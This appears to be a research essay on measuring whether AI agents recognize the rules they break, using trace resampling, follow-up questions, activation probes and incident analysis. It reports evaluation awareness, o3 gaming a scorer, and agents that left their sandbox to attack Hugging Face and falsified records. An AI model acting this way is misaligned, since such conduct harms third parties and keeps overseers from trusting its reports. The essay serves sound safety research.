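The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices about what to recall or recheck. On this view, a reader may not find any dishonest sentence in such a trace.

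Some of the rise was inevitable because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Giving the model more of such a trace would push it toward that answer even if the hint had played no part. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. The gradual shape of the curves and the drop in "Wait" are more informative than the rise itself.

Their job-candidate study found a similar result using regression instead of resampling. The traces almost never mentioned a candidate's apparent ethnicity or sex, but the sentences in them accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between candidates presented as Black women and those presented as white men. The result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

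An agent might likewise never write that the labels are off limits, yet plan its work in a way that avoids them. To test this, a researcher could take the start of such a trace, remove what the user said about the labels from the input, and have the agent continue from there. If the agent then used the labels less often than in fresh runs on the edited input, the norm had probably shaped the reasoning without appearing in it. Here too, the researcher should choose the traces without regard to how they ended.

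### Applying the method to a stated norm

Suppose a researcher cuts the coding agent's trace before the sentence stating the norm and samples continuations from there. The agent uses the labels in 30 of 100 continuations that keep the sentence and in 65 of 100 in which its content never appears. The difference is −35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −48 to −22. At this point in this trace, the statement apparently makes the agent much less likely to violate the norm by using the labels.

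Together with resilience, the size of the effect suggests one of four readings.

| | Large effect on the action | Small effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| **High resilience** | The agent keeps returning to the norm, and stating it changes what the agent does | The agent keeps returning to the norm but acts in much the same way without stating it |
| **Low resilience** | The agent may or may not think of stating the norm, and its conduct depends on whether it does | The agent mentions the norm in passing |

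Low resilience with a large effect may be the most worrying combination for a developer, because whether the agent behaves well then depends on a random draw. It could also be the easiest to fix, for example by adding a reminder to the instructions. High resilience with a small effect could mean that the agent regularly acknowledges the rule and breaks it anyway.

If an agent uses the labels equally often with and without the statement, it could be ignoring the rule, or it could be obeying the rule whether or not it says so. The researcher can tell which from the rates, since an agent that uses the labels in 2% of continuations either way is mostly obeying the rule, while one that uses them in 98% is mostly ignoring it. High resilience, where the agent keeps restating the norm after the statement is removed, also has more than one possible cause. If the file is named "labels_do_not_use",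 every directory listing repeats the norm, and the agent may keep mentioning it for that reason.

These readings apply to a single trace. The invented agent stated the norm in seven of its 20 runs, so a fuller study would repeat the test on all seven and treat each trace's difference as one data point. The other 13 traces contain no statement to remove, but a researcher could add one on-policy by resampling the next sentence until it states the norm. If each sample has a 4.2% chance of doing so, as at a given point in the earlier ten-point example, this would take about 24 attempts on average.

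Where the trace is cut also matters, because the reasoning that leads to a statement may start well before it. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua took two traces in which a model eventually mentioned being tested, and generated 50 continuations from each of seven points. In the first trace, where both the system prompt and the user's message pointed to an evaluation, even continuations from early points often led to the statement. In the second, where the user's message was neutral, the statement stayed unlikely up to the point where the model made it.

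Cutting just before the statement works well in the second trace. In the first, that cut would keep most of what made the statement likely, so the researcher should also try cutting much earlier. Two traces are too few to show which pattern is more common. A norm that the user states plainly at the start may also have an effect more like that of an explicit evaluation prompt.

### Behavior that remains without the statement

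If a model has recognized something, removing every mention of it from the trace may not remove its influence. Researchers have studied this for evaluation awareness with model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular property so that it can be studied. One group of these models learned to write Python type hints (optional notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds) more often in evaluations than in deployment. The type hints are a sign that the model has responded to the evaluation, even if its trace doesn't mention it.

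In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the traces of two such models until a detector found no mention of being tested. In their main model, based on Nemotron, type hints were still 7.0 percentage points more common in evaluation than in deployment. In a smaller model based on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. This difference suggests that how much of the behavior remains depends heavily on the model. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could still distinguish the two contexts better than chance.

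*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a small study by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives more detail on a similar Nemotron model. Its prompts told the model outright either that it was being tested or that it was deployed. The model used type hints in about 70% of evaluation runs and 12% of deployment runs, and nearly all the extra type hints came with a statement about being tested. This made it look as if the statement caused the behavior.

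The researcher then regenerated the responses containing such statements, up to 20 times each, until a judge found none left. The model still used type hints about half the time, compared with a normal rate of around 10%. Resampling from the beginning of the response worked slightly better than resampling from the paragraph before the first mention, but the margins of error were large. Across all evaluation runs, the estimated rate of type hints fell from about 70% to about 40%.

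With no reasoning at all, the rate was only 25%, compared with the 40% that remained without the statement, so the rest of the trace seems to have influenced the behavior too. UK AISI distinguishes three ways the evaluation could affect the behavior. The model may state that it is being tested, it may write related reasoning that never mentions a test (for instance about "professional coding standards"), or the input may affect the answer directly, without going through the trace. UK AISI estimates that the last two routes each accounted for about 15 points of the remaining 40%, and other causes for 10. These estimates assume that the direct route is equally strong with and without reasoning, which the experiment could not check.

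The deployment runs make this result interpretable, and a study of norms would need an equivalent. A researcher could compare runs in which the agent states the norm, runs with that statement removed, and runs on an input without the norm. Suppose the agent uses the labels in 30% of the first group, 50% of the second and 90% of the third. Stating the norm would then account for 20 points of the reduction, and the norm would have lowered the rate by another 40 points without a statement. Someone who compared only the first two groups would miss those 40 points and underestimate the norm's influence.

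In *Model Incrimination* (2026), investigators read a trace to form hypotheses about why a model acted as it did, then change the environment to test them. If a trace suggests that the coding agent misunderstood which file was off limits, they could rename the file and run the agent again. This avoids unnatural edits because the model writes the whole trace itself, but it doesn't measure the effect of a particular sentence.

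### Thresholds, access and cost

Every result of this kind depends on deciding whether a statement is gone. Macar and colleagues set their similarity threshold at the median, which is a relative standard. If almost every replacement sentence states the norm in some form, a median cut-off will still class about half of them as different. Embeddings may also be very similar for "the labels are off limits" and "the labels are not off limits", which have opposite meanings. A judge with a written definition of stated recognition would suit norms better, but if it misses 15% of statements, some of the traces classed as lacking the statement will contain it, and the measured effect will usually be too small. Montoya and colleagues' claim is likewise about detected statements, so missed statements could explain some of the remaining gap.

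To resample from inside a trace, a researcher must be able to read the original text and have the model continue from the middle of it. Macar and colleagues used models that anyone can download. Some commercial services show only a summary of the trace or don't let users continue a partial one, so an outside researcher may have to rely on full reruns and changes to the input.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Testing every sentence of a 100-sentence trace with 100 continuations each takes 10,000 generations, and the blackmail study covered 80 traces. Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. Testing only the sentence that states the norm takes far fewer generations, about 200 continuations per trace plus those for any extra cuts. For their job-candidate study, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces per prompt, resampled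 just once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences, which gave broader coverage but less detail about individual traces.

There may be a shortcut if the aim is only to find where a statement becomes likely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a method by Aranguri that inserts a sentence about being tested at each sentence boundary and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The method separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with 10 to 100 times fewer generations, and the signal was present before the model had written any reasoning. That would fit the first of Kroiz and colleagues' two traces, in which the input had made the statement likely from the start.

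A more basic limitation is that training taught the model organisms a direct link between evaluations and type hints, which a model can add without much thought. Avoiding a forbidden file throughout a long task may require more explicit reasoning, in which case removing the statement could have a larger effect. UK AISI also found that small changes to the prompts greatly reduced the model's response to being tested. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the type-hint models work only on coding tasks and depend on a trained trigger, and built their own model to respond to ordinary signs of a test instead.

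The blackmail results come from a single scenario designed to leave a model few other options. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabeling data in simulated workplaces. Those cases would be a closer test for stated norms, since many workplaces have explicit rules against all three.

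## Evidence from follow-up questions and internal activations

Thirteen of the hypothetical coding agent's 20 runs contain no statement about the norm, and reading those traces more closely won't reveal whether the agent noticed it. A researcher can still use two checks that don't depend on what the traces contain. One is to ask the agent whether its actions fit the user's instructions. The other, which requires access to the model's internals, is to look for the norm in its activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for every token it processes.

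### Asking o3 about its own cheating

METR questioned o3 in this way in 2025. In the first case its post describes, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scoring code would compare the output with a known correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled a synchronization step so that the scorer couldn't measure the program's real running time.

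METR then asked o3 whether this plan would "adhere to the user's intention", and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. To repeat such a question properly, a researcher freezes the run, adds the question to the end of the context and samples a new answer each time, so that no answer influences the next.

o3 answered "no" all ten times, which puts the true rate of "no" at 74% or more with 95% confidence, since 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74. But all ten answers concern one plan, so they show that o3 judged this plan consistently and are weak evidence of how often it would answer "no" about its other plans.

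On some other tasks where o3 cheated, it reliably said that its actions were in line with what users wanted, so it doesn't automatically answer "no" when asked. A "yes" after cheating is harder to interpret. o3 may have misunderstood the task, treated it as a game where tricks are welcome, or defended work it had already done.

### When the question creates the judgment

o3's answers may not describe anything that happened during the run. A driver who hears "Were you allowed to park there?" may look at the sign for the first time, and then answer correctly. In the same way, a question about the user's intention directs a model to compare its action with its instructions, which it may not have done before. Donnelly and colleagues make this point about evaluation awareness: asking the model alters the input, so the answer can't reveal whether the model recognized a test in the original interaction.

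When researchers ask models directly whether a conversation is a test, most models answer yes for most conversations, including ordinary ones with real users. Asking what the user's motive might be produces fewer such answers, but models sometimes treat that question as evidence of a test.

Between model versions, the rates at which a model recognizes evaluations in follow-up answers and mentions them unprompted can change in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI figures for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

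The newer model may have recognized more tests but mentioned fewer of them, or it may have been better at working out the answer when asked. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's caution that other evidence complicates the apparent improvement in unprompted mentions. The follow-up rates also need to be compared with rates from ordinary conversations, because a model that had only become more likely to say "test" would show the same rise.

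### Controls for a leading question

The most useful control is to ask the same question about runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose the coding agent answers "no, this did not fit the user's intention" for about 90% of the runs in which it used the labels. If it gives that answer for about 10% of the runs in which it didn't, the answers distinguish the two groups well. If it does so for about 85% of them, the 90% mostly reflects a tendency to give that answer whether or not it used the labels. The difference between the two rates, Youden's J, is 0.80 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

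The question's wording also needs a control. METR's question doesn't mention cheating, but a yes-or-no question may still suggest that something is wrong. A researcher could reverse it and ask whether the plan departs from the user's intention. An agent with a settled view that it does should answer "no" to METR's version and "yes" to the reversed one, while an agent that tends to say "no" will do so both times. A more neutral option is to ask "How does your program relate to what the user asked for?" and have a judge read the answer. This would miss some agents that recognized the norm, but the question is less leading.

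These controls can show that the agent's answers depend on whether a violation occurred, but not when the agent made the judgment, because a model seeing the run for the first time might answer just as well. A researcher can test for this possibility by giving the transcript to a copy of the model and presenting it as another system's work. If the copy's answers match the agent's, the transcript alone is enough to produce them, and the agent's "no" is weak evidence about what it was thinking during the run.

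Training can also change the answers. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as useful to developers. The model then approved more of its own cheating outputs, and its favorable view of cheating held up in debates and under hostile prompts.

When the model trained on the documents later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without them. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The researchers had hoped that a model that really regarded cheating as acceptable would not become broadly misaligned by learning to cheat. A model's statements about its own cheating can therefore be stable under questioning and still be a poor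 guide to its behavior. The same caution applies to a model that has learned to sound contrite.

An agent's behavior during a run can provide evidence of intent without follow-up questions. Roth and colleagues argue that cheating is deliberate, partly because an agent that uses an exploit once almost always uses it again in the same run. Repetition makes an accidental keystroke or a lucky guess unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because an agent that wrongly believes it may use the labels will also keep using them.

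### Asking before the action

A question asked before the violation avoids one kind of hindsight, because the agent hasn't yet seen the results of its action. Suppose the coding agent has written a plan to load the labels but hasn't opened the file. The researcher copies the whole context and asks the question only in the copy, so the original run isn't affected. If the response in the copy is that the plan goes against the user's wishes, the agent had enough information to make that judgment before acting, although the question may have prompted the judgment.

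Letting some copies continue after they answer would test the objection more directly. If 60% of unquestioned copies use the labels but only 15% of questioned copies do, the question probably introduced a consideration that was missing or too weak in the original run. It may also have made the copies suspect they were being watched, so a third group should get an unrelated question. If the questioned copies say "no" and then use the labels about as often as the unquestioned copies, the violation did not depend on the agent failing to think about the user's wishes.

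Asking a model about cheating in general before the task begins is much less informative. METR notes that models say they would never cheat and then do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared how often five models said they would take shortcuts in written dilemmas with how often they cheated on separate tasks. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, the rank correlation was only 0.30 (p = 0.27). With so few data points, the true relationship could be anything from slightly negative to strongly positive, and the dilemmas and tasks also differed in content.

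In the same study, three models cheated in 264 episodes but clearly explained the conflict they had faced to the user in only 72 (27%). Follow-up questions about the other 192 would show whether the models would explain the conflict when asked, though their answers may not settle what they noticed at the time.

A researcher can also ask the model a question and read its internal activations. *hacktrace* (2026) compares training penalties based on activations recorded while the model writes the code with penalties based on activations from an added question about honesty. The second approach doesn't require the model to answer truthfully, but the added question still changes the input.

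### What a probe measures

A probe looks for information in activations without asking anything. The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own activation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) built probes for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer, the probe's direction is the average difference between their activations:

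v = (1/16) × Σ (a(xᵢ, real user) − a(xᵢ, evaluator))

Here a(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The researchers rescale v to unit length and score a new prompt by a(x) · v, which measures how far its activation lies along v. Lower scores mean the prompt looks more like an evaluation.

The test prompts for the probes came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say false things. In all six models, the probes' AUROC exceeded 0.7 in at least one layer, while random directions stayed near the chance level of 0.5.

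The two sources also differ in topic, style and length, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about testing. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because the prompts in each of the 16 pairs match in style and content. They also cite Devbunova's warning that a prompt's format can confound such results. Probe performance also varied widely between layers, and for some models it fell below chance at several of them, so the best layer's result overstates typical performance.

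### Why the score cannot explain differences between runs

The model computes the activations at the end of the input before it samples its first token, so they are the same in every run on that input, apart from small rounding differences. A probe applied to them would therefore give all 20 of the coding agent's runs the same score, which could not explain why seven traces state the norm and 13 don't.

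A score like this can only help predict the statement rate p(x). If recognition at the end of the input makes a later statement more likely, inputs with more norm-like scores should have higher rates. Testing this requires many inputs and enough runs on each to estimate its rate. A researcher who wants to explain differences between runs on one input has to read the activations after the traces have diverged.

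Heidari and colleagues compared the probe scores with their judge's 0–3 scores for stated evaluation awareness. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and at least 93.9% of its outputs scored zero. The rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer.

Three runs are too few to estimate a low rate well. If an input has a statement rate of 5%, the chance that none of its three outputs contains a statement is 0.95³, or about 86%. The estimated rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it can't equal the true rate.

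| True statement rate | Chance of no statement in three runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 51% |

Even a perfect probe would have a low correlation with such data. Suppose half the inputs have a statement rate of zero and half have a rate of 10%, and a probe identifies the two groups without error. The highest possible correlation between its score and the average of m runs is:

√(between-input variance / (between-input variance + within-input variance / m))

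The between-input variance is 0.0025 and the average within-input variance is 0.045. The correlation would be 0.23 with one run per input, 0.38 with three, and 0.92 with 100. Heidari and colleagues paired the scores output by output, so 0.23 is the relevant ceiling in this example. On this view, the highest value they found, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, is much less of a failure than it looks.

Other results limit that argument. Random directions reached a correlation of 0.134 for the same model, and for four of the six models the real probe did no better than a random one. Reading activations at the end of the response also gave a weak correlation. By then the model had written any statement it would make, and each output had its own activation to compare with its own label, so neither the fixed score nor the small number of runs can explain that result.

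The judge's labels may be part of the explanation. Nearly all the nonzero scores were 1, for "weak or ambiguous" evidence. In one example, Qwen3-32B was playing a football team's spokesperson and wrote that a reporter was "probably skeptical or testing my confidence". The reporter is a character in the scenario, so the remark is little evidence that the model recognized an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues didn't check the judge against human labels. They also limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off later statements.

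A second judge scored the same outputs from 0 to 100 under looser instructions and disagreed with the original judge about most outputs from some models. For the post-trained Olmo models, it gave 57% to 67% of outputs positive scores, compared with 3% to 6% for the original judge. The researchers read 80 outputs that only the second judge had scored highly and found explicit language about evaluation in four. The probe predicted the second judge's scores no better than the original judge's. A better test would use fewer inputs, with perhaps 100 runs on each, and a judge whose errors the researchers had measured.

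### Looking for recognition before the model states it

If a model recognizes a test or a norm partway through a trace, its activations might show this before its words do. But it is hard to check whether a probe is right when the trace doesn't state the recognition, because there is no label to compare against. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it judges that it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations at 11 points in the input, trace and reply.

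The symbol was stable across resampled runs, so a single run per prompt gave a reliable label. Even so, the best of ten linear probes, applied just before the reasoning began, had a median AUROC of only 0.66 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.79 on WildChat but was close to chance on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. A method that translates activations into likely words reached a median of 0.72, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. Applying the probes later in the trace didn't generally improve their results.

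A probe based on the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had a median AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. It scored 0.93 on one benchmark, but the prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The probe may therefore have detected the wording of the question rather than the model's view of it.

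The symbol is an imperfect label for recognizing a test. It was common on multiple-choice exams and rare on safety tests, and it mostly followed cues that a question was exam-like rather than suspicions about the user's intent. It almost never appeared on two benchmarks of agents using tools, even when the model was told in its instructions that an evaluation was under way. Those two benchmarks are the closest to the case of a coding agent with forbidden files, so we can't tell from these results how well a probe for a norm would work in that case.

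Kroiz and colleagues tried a simpler signal, the probability that the next token would be a form of "evaluation". They also tracked "deployed", "not" and, as a control, "banana". In one trace, the probability of "evaluation" jumped where the model was about to discuss the evaluation, with no gradual rise beforehand. In another, it was only around one in ten thousand. They concluded that next-token probabilities were the wrong tool.

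This seems to conflict with Aranguri's result, which found an early signal by measuring the probability of a whole inserted sentence about being tested. The results may differ because a model in the middle of a sentence about file formats has almost no chance of writing "evaluation" next, even if it has noticed that it is being tested, whereas a separate sentence is a natural place to mention it. Resampling from earlier points, as Kroiz and colleagues also did, avoids the problem but requires many more generations.

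### Information a model has and information it uses

A basic probe would probably detect the norm in the coding agent's activations, because the user wrote that the labels are off limits and a model that can read that sentence will represent it in some form. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can recover this information from the activations. The agent may still not have connected the rule with the file it was about to open, or the rule may not have influenced its decision.

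A more demanding probe would use pairs of inputs that both mention the labels, one permitting their use and the other forbidding it, so the probe would have to detect more than the topic. Reading it just before the agent opens the file, and only in traces that haven't yet mentioned the rule, would show whether the distinction is still available when the agent decides. In traces that already state the rule, the probe could succeed by detecting the agent's own words.

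Developers use internal evidence to argue that models know when they are breaking a norm. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 says that analyses of the model's internals indicate awareness that some reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in some episodes where early versions of a previous model broke rules, internal features that Anthropic associates with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the reasoning text left the model's awareness ambiguous.

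Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which a user asked the model to rewrite some code, which required deleting files, but forgot to provide a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead. As it did so, a representation that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

This example is closer to the coding agent's case than anything about evaluations, because it concerns a norm and comes from the moment of the action. But it still depends on the feature being labeled correctly. A feature that responds to text about guilt might also respond to any awkward workaround, so it would be useful to test it on innocent ones. The example also doesn't show that the representation affected the model's behavior, since the model went ahead anyway.

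Researchers can test for influence by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes. Heidari and colleagues steered four models toward the evaluation end of their probe's direction. The average judge score rose by as much as 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, and strong steering made Qwen3-32B return some empty responses. So the direction can affect what a model says about being evaluated, even though its natural variation barely predicted such statements. *Breaking Bad* (2026) uses steering to test whether an internal state associated with a task going badly contributes to cheating. It identifies that state without using any examples of cheating.

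Steering shows what happens when a researcher strengthens a signal, possibly far beyond its usual level. To learn whether the coding agent normally uses what it represents about the rule, a researcher could remove the signal instead. If v is the direction that separates "forbidden" from "permitted", scaled to a length of one, the edited activation is:

a − (a · v)v

Suppose the agent uses the labels in 60% of ordinary runs and 85% of runs with this edit, while removing a random direction leaves the rate at 60%. Then the representation of the rule was keeping the agent from using the labels in some runs, perhaps including some whose traces never mention the rule. If the edit doesn't change the rate, the agent may not have been using the information, or it may also hold the information in a form that this probe doesn't capture.

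## What can be concluded when an incident happened only once

After a real incident, an investigator may have a single trace and no way to run the agent again. People will still want to know whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. For example, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended.

### What one trace can establish

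Suppose the coding agent ran only once, for a real customer. It wrote "The user said these labels are off limits" and opened the file two steps later. This run is enough to conclude that the agent had the instruction in its context, connected it with the right file and stated it before acting. It also proves that the model can produce such a statement on this input. These conclusions would hold even if the next thousand runs never mentioned the norm.

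The trace is much weaker evidence of what the agent tends to do. One trace containing the statement is compatible with the agent making it in anywhere from about 16% to 99% of runs. A single trace also can't show whether the statement affected the action, since that requires a comparison with runs that lack the statement.

Investigators also tend to see only the runs that went wrong. If the agent usually leaves the labels alone after stating the norm, those runs cause no incident and nobody examines them, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that such statements have no effect.

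The investigator can report that "in this run, the agent wrote that the labels were off limits and then used them." The claim that "the agent knowingly breaks rules like this one" would need more evidence. If the trace had contained no such statement, the investigator could report that it was absent but could not conclude that the violation was an oversight.

### Replaying a run from a saved state

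If the operator saved enough information, the investigator can load the agent's state from some point in the run and generate new continuations. This is called a replay, and it lets researchers sample repeatedly from a single event.

| What to save | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A later version under the same product name may behave differently |
| Full context at the restart point | A missing instruction or earlier remark changes the input |
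| Tool results, files and the state of connected services | The agent may otherwise find different information |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and top-p affect the statement rate |

The rebuilt context has to match the one the model actually had, which may differ from the full history of the run. In the Hugging Face incident described below, some agents' computing environments crashed and reverted to an earlier state, which erased the agents' memory of recent work. In its trace, one agent discusses messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Rebuilding this agent's context from its full history would give it information it no longer had.

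Replays from the beginning estimate how often the agent states the norm on the original input, while replays from just before the violation estimate how often it does so after everything it has read and written by then. An incident that occurs in one of every 500 runs has only a 63% chance of appearing in 500 replays from the beginning, but it might be common in replays from a later point. Failing to reproduce an incident from the beginning is therefore weak evidence that it was a fluke.

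Suppose the agent didn't state the norm in the original trace, but did in 30 of 100 replays started just before it opened the file. This suggests that, from that point, the agent would state the norm about 30% of the time. We still couldn't tell whether it noticed the norm in the original run. Even if it stated the norm in 99 of the replays, the original could have been a rare run in which it didn't notice.

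Someone with the model's weights can get closer to the original run by feeding the recorded text back through the model without sampling anything new. This recomputes the original activations, apart from small rounding differences, and they could then use a probe to look for the norm in those activations. The result would still have the usual limitations of probing, including that the model may have held the information without using it.

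Replaying an agent's run is also difficult because once the new run takes an action that the original did not, there is no recorded tool result to return. Researchers can let the agent use live services, but these may have changed, and using them to replay a cyberattack would be reckless. Researchers can also simulate the missing result, but an unconvincing simulation may make the model suspect a test.

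### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board. Roughly 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

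Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026. They could not replay any runs of the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, but they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long.

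The instructions stated the norm explicitly: each agent was to use only the specified weakness. The investigators report that agents often acknowledged they were acting outside their task and carried on. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another continued the attack but chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines.

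METR doesn't report how many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. The investigators had an AI model look for such statements in 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts from an early set of about 285, and they describe the result only as "often". They later ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but none looked for recognition of this. Nobody can calculate the rate of such statements, because the exact sample size and the number of positive cases are both missing.

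The investigators also saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task. If this finding comes from the same sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts with such a conclusion is about 26% for 10 transcripts and 10% for 30. These bounds assume that the transcripts were independent and that the AI model missed no such conclusion.

The investigators did publish counts for some related questions. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents or the group. A search of all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human found only three to six genuine cases, and none of those agents tried to. A similar search for agents that acknowledged the attack was out of scope would have given at least a rough rate.

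The judge for most of this work was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warns that AI analysis of this kind is often unreliable and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It might therefore have read an admission charitably and failed to flag it. Agents also falsified small parts of the record in at least 96 transcripts, although a search found no attempts to manipulate the reasoning text.

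### Why 1,300 transcripts are not 1,300 samples

The transcripts can't serve as repeated runs on one input. The agents had different target programs and budgets and ran on two different models. Even agents with the same task soon had different contexts. For instance, the agent that started the message board had the same task as one that arrived about ten hours later, but the later agent had a larger budget, read its predecessor's notes and went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents.

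The agents also influenced one another. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. If an influential message had described the attack as out of scope but worthwhile, hundreds of agents might have repeated the idea in their traces, though most of them would not have arrived at it independently.

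Even weak dependence between agents' results greatly reduces the information the transcripts provide about a rate. If the correlation between any two agents' results were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 1,299 × 0.05, or about 66. The 1,300 transcripts would then provide about as much information as 20 independent runs.

Another limitation is that the investigators found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched at least 20,000, the agents that joined were at most 3.5% of the total. Agents that recognized early on that cheating was off limits, and never looked for a way to do it, are probably missing from the data.

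The results may not apply to other models either. OpenAI says the main model had trained while agents already had access to an unintended message board and the internet. A model without that history might behave differently on the same tasks.

### How selected quotations can mislead

With this many transcripts, a search for a striking sentence will probably find one. If runs were independent and one in a thousand contained a statement of recognition, the chance of finding at least one in 1,300 runs would be:

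1 − 0.999^1,300 ≈ 73%

At a rate of one in a hundred, about 13 runs would contain such an incident. Damning quotations from those runs could fill a page, even though 99% of the runs would contain nothing of the kind.

Five quotations from five different transcripts show that at least 5 of the 1,300 transcripts (0.4%) contain a statement that the agent was out of scope, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%. The claim that agents "often" recognized that they were out of scope therefore depends on the scan of 10 to 30 transcripts.

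Selection is even easier in very long runs, because the agent has more chances to mention the norm at least once. For runs lasting days, it is more useful to know how often the agent mentioned the norm and whether it did so shortly before the action in question.

Readers also need the agent's exact words to judge whether a passage counts as stated recognition. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included over 100 verbatim excerpts from traces, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. They had to paraphrase others, and in places they were unsure what the original meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for containing essentially no verbatim model reasoning, which leaves readers unable to check OpenAI's interpretation of the agents' behavior.

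### What to publish beside a quotation

A report that quotes a trace should also give the number of runs, how the researchers chose them and how many contained a similar statement. It should identify the judge, with its error rates if anyone measured them, and give the model version, prompt and sampling settings. For the invented coding agent, the note could read:

> We ran the agent 20 times on the same input at a temperature of 1 and included every run. A language-model judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 labeled the traces. The agent stated the norm in 7 runs (35%, 95% interval 18% to 57%, not corrected for judge errors). We chose this quotation at random from those 7 runs. The model version and full prompt are in the appendix.

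AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows why the total number of runs matters. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and reviewed every run. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (95% interval: 11% to 35%). The other was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

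The runs also differed in their conditions. AISI used two versions of the challenge, some runs had a misconfigured prompt, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The counts cover what the agents did, not whether they said they recognized a norm, and AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit their use of the internet, so a judge looking for stated recognition would first have to decide which unstated norms applied.

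When only one run exists, the note should state this and give no rate. It should also explain how the investigator found the trace, because a trace examined after a violation is not a random sample of the agent's behavior. If the agent could read other agents' messages, the note should include any that mentioned the norm before the agent did.

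## What it would mean to say the model recognized the norm

Readers who accept every figure in an incident report can still disagree about whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. In 7 of its 20 runs, the invented coding agent wrote that the labels were off limits. One reader may conclude that it knew in every run, another that it knew only in those seven, and a third that "knew" is the wrong word for a language model.

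Philosophers would mostly treat this as a dispute about belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as, roughly, taking something to be the case. To recognize the norm, the agent has to believe that using the labels would break it. Theories of belief differ about what that requires, so they lead to at least five readings of the same 20 runs.

| Reading | The 7 runs with the statement | The 13 runs without it |
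|---|---|---|
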